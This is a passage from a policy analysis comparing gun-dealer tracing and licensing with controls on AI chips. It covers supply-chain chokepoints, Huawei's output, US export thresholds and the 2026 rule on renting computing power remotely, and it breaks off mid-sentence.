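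Trace data have other limits. Police don't trace every gun they recover, and a traced gun may not have been fired at anyone. A trace also identifies only the first known retail buyer. In an older national ATF report, that buyer was the person found with the gun for only about 12 per cent of traced guns.

The time between sale and recovery is more informative, because a gun that reaches a criminal within months is more likely to have come from a buyer who never meant to keep it. ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment*, a four-volume study finished in January 2025, includes this interval for nearly 1.5 million guns traced between 2017 and 2021. The median was 1,293 days, or about three and a half years. The share of guns recovered within a year of sale rose from 19.3 per cent in 2017 to 32.3 per cent in 2021. Americans bought unusually large numbers of guns in 2020 and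 2021, which would have raised that share even if dealers were no more careless than before.

Until it paused the programme in 2025, ATF sent letters demanding information from dealers with at least 25 traced guns in a year, mainly to collect details of the second-hand guns they took in. KIOS's *Gun control group sues ATF over records release* (2026) reports that information from these letters had helped ATF trace more than 190,000 firearms between 2000 and 2021. The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the industry's trade association, objected that the letters "name-and-shame" shops for crimes they had nothing to do with. That complaint could be fair for a large and careful shop. A threshold based on traces per thousand guns sold would address much of it, though ATF would need each dealer's sales figures to apply one.

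### The Milwaukee shop

In the late 1990s, one Milwaukee shop sold more than half of the guns that police there recovered from criminals soon after retail sale. On 9 May 1999, a local newspaper reported that the shop led the country in crime guns. The next day, the shop stopped selling "Saturday night specials", small, cheap handguns popular with criminals. This gave researchers an unusual chance to study what happens when a single dealer linked to many crime guns changes its practice.

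Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli (2006), in *Effects of a Gun Dealer's Change in Sales Practices*, counted guns that police recovered within a year of sale, before and after the change, and compared Milwaukee with three other cities. They estimated these reductions:

| Guns recovered within a year of sale | Change |
|---|---|
| Small, cheap handguns, from any dealer | −96% |
| All guns from this shop | −73% |
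| All guns, from any dealer | −44% |

Other dealers don't seem to have taken over the trade. If the shop had supplied 55 per cent of these guns, a 73 per cent fall in the number it supplied would by itself have cut the city's total by about 40 per cent (0.55 × 0.73). The actual fall was slightly larger. In the formula for harm prevented, the share not replaced was therefore close to 1, at least for new guns. But the study could not detect criminals who switched to older or stolen guns, and fewer new guns in criminal hands may not mean fewer shootings.

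The improvement didn't last. The same research group later found that the number of guns passing quickly from the shop to criminals rose sharply after Congress restricted the release of trace data in 2003. The owner surrendered the licence in 2006 after ATF took action, according to Security Today's *Federal Gun Policy Prompted Dramatic Increase in the Flow of Guns* (2012). Webster thought the surrender supported the view that the dealer's own practices had caused the increase. The timing also fits the idea that publicity had kept the shop careful, but one shop is weak evidence that a federal law was to blame.

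A second study, *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers* (Webster, Bulzacchelli and colleagues, 2006), examined Chicago, Detroit and Gary, where the authorities had sent undercover officers to pose as illegal buyers and then sued the dealers who sold to them. After the stings, new guns reached criminals about 46 per cent less often in Chicago. The flow declined gradually in Detroit and did not clearly change in Gary. Together, the studies are fairly good evidence that dealers can cut the supply of new crime guns when they have a reason to.

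### Where prisoners got their guns

In 2016, the US Bureau of Justice Statistics asked state and federal prisoners who had possessed a gun during their offence where they got it. Only 7 per cent had bought it under their own name from a licensed dealer. About 43 per cent had got it on the street or from the underground market, 25 per cent from a relative or friend or as a gift, and 6 per cent by stealing it. Prisoners may lie or forget, and the survey leaves out offenders who were not caught. However, the 7 per cent is fairly close to the 12 per cent in ATF's trace data, which came from police and dealers' records.

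A smaller survey of jail inmates in Chicago found that nearly all were barred from owning a gun when arrested, yet most had been heavily involved with guns. NSSF (2019) quotes these results as evidence that criminals ignore gun laws and argues for enforcing existing laws instead of passing new ones. The surveys show that a background check at the counter directly stops few offenders. But dealers are still relevant, because the cousin or street seller who supplies an offender usually got the gun from someone who got it from a shop. In ATF's *Following the Gun* (2000), the agency's director wrote that "virtually every crime gun in the United States starts off as a legal firearm".

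A firearm dealer's duty to check buyers affects only people who go to a dealer, perhaps one armed offender in ten. The duty to record sales covers far more, because it applies to almost every commercially made gun, including those that change hands several times before a crime.

### How guns leave the record

Straw purchases get past the background check because the person who takes it is eligible to buy the gun. The dealer may still notice warning signs, such as a companion choosing the gun or handing over the cash. In 2009 an 18-year-old, too young to buy a handgun from a dealer, shot two Milwaukee police officers with a pistol that another man had bought for him at the successor to the shop in Webster's study. In 2015 a jury ordered the successor shop to pay the officers nearly $6 million. Tracing is more useful than screening here because it leads to the straw buyer, who has signed a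 false statement. After the 2024 shooting at Kansas City's Super Bowl victory rally, federal agents traced handguns to straw purchasers, according to R Street Institute's *Understanding Federal Law Enforcement in the United States Part 5* (2026).

Private sales lie largely outside the federal system. Occasional sellers don't have to check the buyer or keep a record, although some states require more. ATF's *Commerce in Firearms in the United States* (2000) estimated that Americans bought about 2 million second-hand guns a year and 4.5 million new ones. Anyone who repeatedly buys and sells guns mainly for profit counts as a dealer and needs a licence, but this definition is vague. ATF reported in its 2024 volume on trafficking investigations that unlicensed dealing and straw purchases each featured in about 40 per cent of cases. A rule issued that year was meant to clarify who counts as a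 dealer, but ATF now intends to rescind it. The repeal won't change the law itself, as ATF's *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers* notes, but prosecutors may find it harder to prove that a seller knew when a licence was required.

State laws can stop some of this trade and push some of it elsewhere. *Firearm laws and the network of firearm movement among US states*, which used trace data from 2010 to 2017, found that states with more gun laws supplied crime guns to fewer states and received them from more. It also cites earlier evidence that after Virginia limited buyers to one handgun a month in 1993, police in the north-east traced fewer crime guns to it relative to other south-eastern states. The pattern is consistent with traffickers buying where the rules are weakest, as they did with drug precursors. But states with different laws also differ in other ways, and the study allowed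 for only some of them.

Theft bypasses the seller's judgement. In the California study of handguns sold since 1996, a gun reported stolen was about nine times as likely as other guns to turn up in a crime, and a lost gun about three times as likely. Licensed dealers must report thefts from their stock, but federal law doesn't require most private owners to report thefts. If police trace a stolen gun that nobody reported, they will be led to a burglary victim, who may at first look like a trafficker.

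Gun regulators have to contend with existing stock in a way that drug regulators don't, because a gun can work for a century, while people use up ephedrine within months. Americans own about 400 million guns, so criminals would still have an enormous supply if all new sales stopped. Police still trace tens of thousands of guns a year to sales more than two decades old.

### Guns assembled at home

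A home-assembled gun may never pass through a dealer as a finished weapon and may have no serial number. Some people print or machine the main part, the frame or receiver. Others buy a kit in which that part needs a little drilling before it works. Kit makers claimed they were selling parts, not firearms, so they sold the kits without background checks. Home assembly is a form of substitution, much like the switch from ephedrine powder to tablets.

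Police submitted 92,702 of these guns for tracing between 2017 and 2023, about 4 per cent of all traced crime guns, according to ATF figures in Everytown's *The Supply Side of Violence*. The annual number rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to about 27,500 in 2023, though some of the increase may be due to police learning to recognise and report them. Traces seldom succeed because a gun without a serial number has no paper trail.

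In 2022 ATF issued a rule that treats many kits and partly finished frames as firearms. Their commercial sellers must get a licence, add serial numbers and run background checks. Manufacturers and gun owners sued, arguing that Congress had given ATF power over firearms, not over things that might become firearms. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. The majority reasoned that at least some kits are complete enough to fall within the Gun Control Act. Because the challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, the court didn't have to decide which other products it covers, and makers can still contest individual ones.

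The Trump administration ordered ATF to review the rule, which it had inherited. ATF proposed or issued more than 30 other changes to gun regulations in 2026, but in May it said it was still reviewing this rule and would publish a proposal if it decided on changes. Even if the rule survives, it doesn't cover someone who prints a frame at home for personal use.

### Keeping a record after the first sale

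Dealer licensing covers new sales and depends on a serial number that stays with the gun. To follow the gun through later private sales, a government has to make sellers use a dealer or report the transfer themselves. Both options rely on millions of individual sellers, whose transactions officials can't see, rather than a few tens of thousands of supervised businesses. A seller's main reason to comply is that a later trace might lead back to them, which is a weak deterrent if no record shows they ever had the gun.

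Privacy also matters to compliance. ATF's 2026 proposal would have dealers keep forms from voluntary checks on private sales for only 90 days, unless the check led to a refusal. ATF expects that a longer period would discourage people from having the checks. The shorter period might lead more buyers to go through a check, but the second owner would still be missing from any later trace. Anyone designing a know-your-customer duty for sellers of AI chips would face the same choice between encouraging checks on resales and keeping the records needed to trace them.

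Starting with new items is still worthwhile, because recently sold guns account for so many crimes. Suppose a government recorded every resale of guns made from today onwards, and Americans bought 15 million new guns a year. After three and a half years, these guns would make up only about 12 per cent of the stock, but they would account for about half of the guns police could trace to a buyer if the interval between sale and recovery stayed as it was between 2017 and 2021.

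## Choosing the control point in the AI chip supply chain

American gun regulators supervise about 78,000 businesses. Far fewer companies handle AI chips before they reach users, and one Dutch company makes nearly all the advanced machines that print the chips' circuits. A government can therefore choose where in the supply chain to control chips. Rules near the start of the chain cover the fewest firms, but they take longer to affect anyone's computing power and give officials no information about how people use it.

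### Six stages of the supply chain

An AI chip is a package with two main parts: a logic die, which does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stores data and feeds it to the die. A fabrication plant makes dies by building up circuits layer by layer on a silicon wafer, using lithography machines that print the circuit patterns with light. Memory makers stack memory dies to produce HBM. A manufacturer then mounts the logic dies and memory close together on a densely wired base, a step called advanced packaging. Nvidia designs and sells chips, but other companies manufacture them. Server makers build the chips into racks, and data-centre owners install and run them.

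| Stage | Serious suppliers | Leading firm and share | Main host country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | 1 | ASML, nearly all advanced machines (2025) | Netherlands |
| Chip fabrication | 1 leader, with 2 or 3 behind it | TSMC, about 90% of advanced chips (undated) | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3, plus new Chinese makers | SK Hynix, the largest in recent years | South Korea |
| Chip design | About 5 | Nvidia, over 60% of AI computing power (January 2026) | United States |
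| Server assembly | A dozen or more | Foxconn, well short of a monopoly | Taiwan, with plants in many countries |
| Data centres | 5 very large owners and many smaller ones | The five together, 71% of AI computing power (end of 2025) | United States |

The lithography entry comes from Blablová and Rahman (2025), *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The TSMC figure, from MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*, is the least certain, and it covers all advanced chips, not only AI chips. Nvidia's share comes from *AI chip production* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power and other trends in AI. Epoch AI lists Google and Amazon as the next largest designers.

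The combined share of the five large owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Chip design, by contrast, may be becoming less concentrated. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's own chips doubled in a single quarter of 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents. A rule that covered only Nvidia would miss a growing part of the supply.

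A stage with more suppliers can limit production more than the stage with the fewest. In 2025 the shortages were in packaging and memory, not logic dies, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A restriction on memory could therefore reduce chip output sooner than one on lithography, even though memory has more suppliers.

### How chips do on the six questions

Training a leading general-purpose model takes large numbers of AI chips, but they don't have to be American. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In April 2026 DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model, which it said it had optimised for Ascend. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had done some of the training on Ascend chips. Cunningham points out in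 *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Huawei didn't specify whether "training" meant the expensive initial stage or the cheaper work that follows.

Chips meet two criteria for a good control point, since they have few suppliers and those suppliers would take a long time to replace. Epoch AI doubts that China will produce its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

Inspectors can count chips one by one, but the usual unit, the H100-equivalent, can mislead them because it measures only arithmetic speed. If Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output in 2028 would be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's in H100-equivalents but 3.2 per cent in memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can move data in and out of memory. Memory bandwidth matters most for running a finished model, because the chip has to read the weights repeatedly. A limit based only on arithmetic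 speed would therefore be too lenient towards chips designed for running models.

Because the top of the chain is a near-monopoly, a buyer refused there has nowhere else to go, but suppliers find it hard to tell which buyers are lawful. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million logic dies for Huawei shell companies after the American controls began. Huawei's 910C chip uses two dies, so 2 million would be enough for about a million chips, more than the 800,000 AI chips Huawei is thought to have made in 2025. The official customer for at least some of the dies was a Chinese firm called Sophgo. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter and maintains that it has followed the rules.

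### A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare chips with uranium, starting with the similarities. Both are scarce, take a great deal of capital to produce, and can serve peaceful or harmful ends. Both also have a numerical measure of quality, which is enrichment level for uranium and operations per watt for chips.

But an enrichment plant processes uranium, whereas chips process data. Sastry and colleagues therefore also compare a single chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. This changes which part of the nuclear regime is the best precedent. IAEA inspectors measure uranium as it moves through a plant, and nobody can do the same for data. An AI regulator would have to track the machines instead, which the IAEA found much harder in Iran than tracking declared uranium.

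Chips also emit no radiation, so the port detectors that can pick up some nuclear material inside a container would miss a crate of processors. Inspectors also use radiation to confirm that nuclear material is what its owner says it is. For chips, they would have to rely on serial numbers, paperwork and physical inspection, at least until they can verify a chip's identity or location electronically.

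The centrifuge comparison is useful in another way. Nuclear analysts estimate a country's "breakout time", the minimum time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. A similar calculation works for AI. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. With the earlier assumption that chips reach 30 per cent of their peak speed, a training run the size of GPT-4's would take

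2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (990 × 10¹² × 0.3 × 81,000) ≈ 830,000 seconds,

or about ten days. A run 100 times larger would take about 2.6 years. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has roughly 14 times Horinger's capacity and could do the larger run in about 67 days. (Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so Horinger would probably be slower than this.) Limits on chips therefore often determine when a developer can train a model of a given size, rather than whether it ever can.

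Chips are a better control point than nuclear technology in one respect, which is that many steps in their supply chain have fewer suppliers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting governments, keeps a list of goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Sastry and colleagues make the same comparison and add that some steps have a single company. Khan's network was able to get centrifuge parts from an ordinary precision workshop in Malaysia, but a workshop of that kind could not make an advanced lithography machine.

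### Upstream and downstream controls

Upstream controls, which apply to lithography machines, fabrication or memory, are cheap to supervise but slow to take effect. Factories can keep using machines they already own, and Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the chip that uses it. Buyers can also stock up before a control begins. Chinese firms accumulated more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips, before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026, more than a year after the controls began, and they will not have their full effect until then. Governments could shorten the delay by giving less notice of new restrictions, but lawful buyers would then have less time to adjust.

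A downstream control applies to data centres, whose operators know their customers and can stop a job the same day. That makes them the only gatekeepers in the chain that could act as Kraakman's chaperone. Five firms own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but the rest is spread over many owners in many countries. A government can't easily supervise the foreign owners, who are the ones a smuggler would be likely to supply.

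Controls on the sale of finished chips fall between the two. There are still only a few sellers, and a refused sale affects the buyer as soon as the chips would have arrived. But there are many more items to control, with Nvidia alone on course to sell about 5.9 million chips in 2026. More companies also handle the chips when they are built into servers, and some smuggled chips appear to have reached China inside servers shipped through Malaysia.

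Rapid growth in the stock of AI chips makes any control on new chips more effective. Americans add only about 4 per cent to their stock of guns each year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, a country with 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power that received no new chips would have about 4 per cent after one year (10 ÷ 2.5) and 1.6 per cent after two. However, it would still have its original chips and could do everything it could do before.

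The right stage to control depends on whom the control is meant to stop. A large country might build its own chip industry, so controls aimed at it have to cover chipmaking machines and memory. A terrorist group can't build a chip factory, so upstream controls are largely irrelevant to it. It would have to buy, steal or rent computing power, so controls on sales and data centres matter more.

### The case for treating chips like enriched uranium

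Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal to treat chips like enriched uranium is strongest when applied to such groups, because tracking existing chips blocks one of their main routes to a powerful model. Nuclear history also suggests that strict control can coexist with a large civil industry. Sastry and colleagues point out that the world has produced a great deal of nuclear power without any nuclear terrorism, and they partly credit the control regime.

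Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its AI regulations. This would give governments that want the chips a reason to accept inspections, just as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does by offering its members help with civil nuclear technology.

One objection is that chips have too many lawful uses. Companies buy millions of them a year, and the same model can run a chatbot or search for new medicines. Checks on every buyer would mostly inconvenience innocent people, as they did with cold tablets. But a leading Nvidia chip costs roughly $40,000, so even a $400 check would add only 1 per cent to the price. Regulators could also exempt small orders and still cover most of the world's computing power. That exemption will become harder to defend as AI gets cheaper. In *A Framework for the Private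 Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) expects the cost of a given AI capability to fall about tenfold within about a year. If the number of chips needed fell at the same rate, a task that takes 10,000 chips today would take 100 in two years, and regulators would have to check small buyers or stop trying to control that task.

Ball also objects to concentrating power. He argues that absolute control over AI development is unachievable and may be undesirable, whoever holds it. He would have the government authorise private bodies to certify developers that volunteer, and would protect certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A supporter of chip controls can answer that licensing chip purchases is far from absolute control, and that five companies already hold most of the computing power. Belfield's proposed international agency would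 also have a duty to spread access to AI as well as restrict it.

That answer is convincing for a register of who owns large numbers of chips, but less so for a system in which every large purchase needs official approval, because an official who can refuse chips to a terrorist can also refuse them to a company that has annoyed the government. Belfield's most ambitious proposal, a US-led partnership that would carry out the largest training runs itself, would concentrate power further. A licensing law should at least list the permitted grounds for refusal and let buyers appeal to a court.

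The best-supported objection to controls is that they encourage excluded countries to build a rival supply chain. Nvidia had about 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before the American controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has lobbied against restrictions, said in May 2025 that its share had fallen to 50 per cent. Chinese developers who can't buy enough Nvidia chips have to work with Huawei's, and the faults they find help Huawei improve them. But China already wanted its own chips. A government plan from 2017, five years before the first major American restrictions on AI chips, identified hardware as one of the country's weaknesses in AI.

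Selling more chips to China might slow the growth of its own chip industry, but it would also give China more computing power immediately. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a case in which the United States exports 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so these chips would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's estimated output for the year. If the aim is to limit China's computing power over the next few years, the controls are probably worth the encouragement they give to Huawei. Over a longer period, whether they are worth it depends on how quickly Chinese production can grow.

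### China's memory bottleneck

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. The mix of memory in these chips shows how Huawei is getting around the controls.

| Huawei chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
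| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16 per cent of these chips use Chinese-made HBM, and about a third depend on foreign supplies. The other half use a slower substitute. The 950PR moves data in and out of memory at half the speed of the older 910C, so Huawei has aimed it at the stage of running a model that depends least on memory speed, when the model processes the user's request.

Huawei's total output is about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. Logic dies are not currently limiting Huawei's output. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip fabricator, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. If SMIC used all its capacity for Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year.

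Huawei's share of China's new computing power is harder to estimate. If Nvidia accounts for 60 per cent of world output in 2026, the total is about 38 million H100-equivalents. China has received about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, including chips it makes itself. Huawei supplies nearly a quarter of China's new computing power if China still receives 10 per cent of the world total, and nearly half if tighter controls have cut that to 5 per cent.

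Chinese memory production is growing quickly. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects this to reach 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI nevertheless projects that Huawei will stay far behind:

- With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.
- If it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese makers, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach about 11 per cent.
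- On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, it would produce 12 to 18 million in 2030. That is still less than a fifth of Nvidia's projected output for 2028.

Huawei stays behind Nvidia because its bottleneck shifts from memory to chip manufacturing. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei could get from Chinese makers, but by 2028 the ratio falls to 11. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, and it can't easily catch up without advanced lithography machines. Memory controls therefore matter most now, and lithography controls will matter more from about 2028. A government that traded away its lithography controls because memory was the current bottleneck would probably regret it within a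 few years.

These projections depend on uncertain estimates of Chinese factories, and the choice of measure affects how large the gap looks. In 2025, Blablová and Rahman, also writing for Epoch AI, found that the best Western chip was only three times as fast as the best Chinese one; in the later estimate, it was nearly seven times as fast. The two estimates compared different chips, and the earlier one used 16-bit arithmetic while the later one used 4-bit, which newer Nvidia chips do especially fast. Even at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, Nvidia's output from 2026 to 2028 would be more than 20 times what Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone.

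### How long the chokepoint will last

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that world sales of AI computing power were doubling about every nine months, equivalent to the 2.5-fold yearly growth mentioned above. Growth has slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 and may slow further.

While sales grow this fast, a country cut off from the main supply falls further behind even if its own production increases. If a control is meant to preserve a lead over China, the chip chokepoint could plausibly last until about 2030. Huawei plans to start stacking logic dies vertically that year to make up for SMIC's limits, and Chinese lithography machines might follow.

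The chokepoint will fail sooner if the purpose is to stop anyone from training a model above some fixed level of danger. A million H100-equivalents, the amount Huawei might produce in 2028 without foreign memory, could in principle complete a GPT-4-sized training run in 19 hours and one 100 times larger in 78 days. So even 1 per cent of Nvidia's output is a great deal of computing power, and better algorithms will allow the same chips to train more capable models.

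Some proposals would extend control by building it into the chips, for example with a tamper-resistant meter that counts operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that this would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years before enough chips had it. Work that began at the end of 2026 would therefore finish between 2032 and 2034, by which time Chinese chips without such meters might be much more competitive. Getting the meters into enough chips could take less time than estimated, because if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chips less than two years old will always hold about 84 per cent of the computing power ever sold. Sales growth would not shorten development, so a government that may want these meters in the early 2030s needs to pay for the engineering now.

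## Licensing chip sales and rented computing power

The United States controls AI chips mainly at the point of sale. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, has required a licence to sell the most powerful chips to China. It first based this requirement on the chip's performance and later on where the buyer was headquartered. But until November 2026 Chinese companies could rent the same chips in countries such as Malaysia, and by one estimate they got about a quarter of their AI computing power that way. BIS now expects chip sellers and data centres to find out who is renting. This is much harder than checking who is buying, and lawyers question whether BIS has the power to require all of it.

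### How the rule identifies a controlled chip

US export rules rate each chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. It counts as two operations and makes up most of a chip's work when training or running a model. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. An H100 can do about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is roughly 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the more exact figure of 15,832.

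TPP includes bit length because chips process shorter numbers faster. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but each number has half as many bits, so the score stays about the same. Officials can calculate TPP from the maker's published specifications without testing the chip. Like the H100-equivalent, TPP leaves out memory and the connections between chips.

### Chips designed to fall outside the limits

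The original rule of October 2022 required a licence for any chip that both scored at least 4,800 on a measure much like TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, which scored 4,992, met both conditions. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, a version with connections limited to 400 gigabytes a second, and made a similar version of the H100, called the H800. Both did arithmetic as fast as the originals, but their slower connections were a handicap in large training runs, where thousands of chips have to share results.

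If a chip needs a licence only when it meets two tests, its maker can avoid the rule by getting below either threshold, and will choose the one its customers care about less. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, so any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. As Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes, it also added a test of performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this test, a maker could split one powerful chip into several small ones that each scored below 4,800. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 10, well above the limit of 5.92 that BIS set for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600.

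BIS also created a middle band of weaker chips that companies could sell to China only after notifying BIS. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the middle band began for a chip of its density. The H20 moved data in and out of memory faster than the H100 did, which made it good at running finished models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too.

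Chip designers will design chips to fall just under any limit a regulator publishes. BIS could have reduced this problem by measuring memory speed from the start, since the H20 was weak only on the properties BIS had chosen to measure. BIS could also have set the limits lower, but then more ordinary chips would have needed licences.

### Checking the buyer as well as the chip

Limiting the performance of chips sold to China does little if a Chinese company can take delivery in another country. In October 2023 BIS therefore extended its licence requirements to 43 countries, and to companies operating abroad but headquartered in China. Sellers now had to check who owned the buyer as well as where the chips were going.

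The Biden administration went much further in January 2025, in its last days in office, with a rule requiring a licence to export advanced chips to any country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists the exceptions. Buyers in 18 allied countries and territories, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could avoid individual licences. For many other countries, BIS would normally approve applications up to a national cap. Small buyers could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence. Some large data-centre companies could get a single approval for sites around the world if they kept at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain partner countries.

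A worldwide requirement prevents smugglers from simply moving to a country without one, but it also affects many buyers who have nothing to do with China. Industry and several US partners protested, and in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, though it had no replacement ready. Exporters couldn't be sure which older requirements had survived, and it was June 2026 before *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) reported guidance on one of the main ones, which confirmed that companies headquartered in China still needed a licence wherever they took delivery.

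### Case-by-case licences for the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had been reviewing applications to sell advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial, refusing them unless there was a strong reason to approve. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. This time BIS had set the limits to fit two existing chips, Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of 15,832, and AMD's MI325X, with 20,919.

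To qualify for this review, an exporter must certify that:

- its total shipments of the product to China and Macau will be no more than half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States;
- the exports won't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them;
- the buyer will screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment to confirm the chips' performance.

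The exporter must also list any remote users located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

The volume cap protects American customers better than it limits China. A company that had sold 2 million units of a chip in the United States could apply to send 1 million to China, enough for some very large training runs. The cap also applies to each product separately, so a second supplier with a similar chip has its own allowance. A regulator who wanted to limit what Chinese developers could train would have to cap their total computing power.

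On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced an unusual disclosure of licensing data. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to Chinese companies, about 26 per cent of the 3.4 million that suppliers had asked to sell. Since an H200 equals an H100 in TPP and an MI325X exceeds it, the approvals came to at least about 880,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

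The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). These four companies account for 31 per cent of the approved chips, and all are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have links to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, doubted that the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the risk to national security. The department replied that its January rule had added significant security requirements.

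Very few of these chips seem to have reached China. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that none had arrived by May and that a Commerce Department official said in July that very few had been shipped. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The approvals are therefore better evidence of how much BIS was willing to allow than of how much computing power China gained.

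The January rule also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China. Alibaba could hope for a licence to install H200s in China but had little chance of getting one for its own data centre in Malaysia, although it could rent Nvidia chips there from someone else.

### Why renting defeats a control on shipments

When a company rents computing power, the chips stay where they are. For example, a Chinese developer sends its code and data over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia, trains a model on the chips there, and downloads the weights. The chips crossed a border only when they were shipped to Malaysia, and the buyer was a Malaysian company that could lawfully have them.

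Data centres multiplied in South-East Asia to meet this demand. Countries in the region quickly rose in the ranking of importers of American AI chips, and companies invested more than $30 billion in data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power, slightly more than smuggling did. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports both estimates.

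Rented computing power is easier to supervise than chips that have been sold in one respect, because the operator keeps the chips and can cut off a customer at any time. This helps control how someone runs a model. It helps less with training, because a developer who has downloaded the weights no longer needs the data centre that produced them.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS published an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, in the Federal Register on 19 November 2026, effective the same day. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise the rule afterwards. The bureau's own announcement attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

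A seller needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. A company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there also counts. The data centre can be anywhere in the world outside the United States. For a seller, the process works roughly like this:

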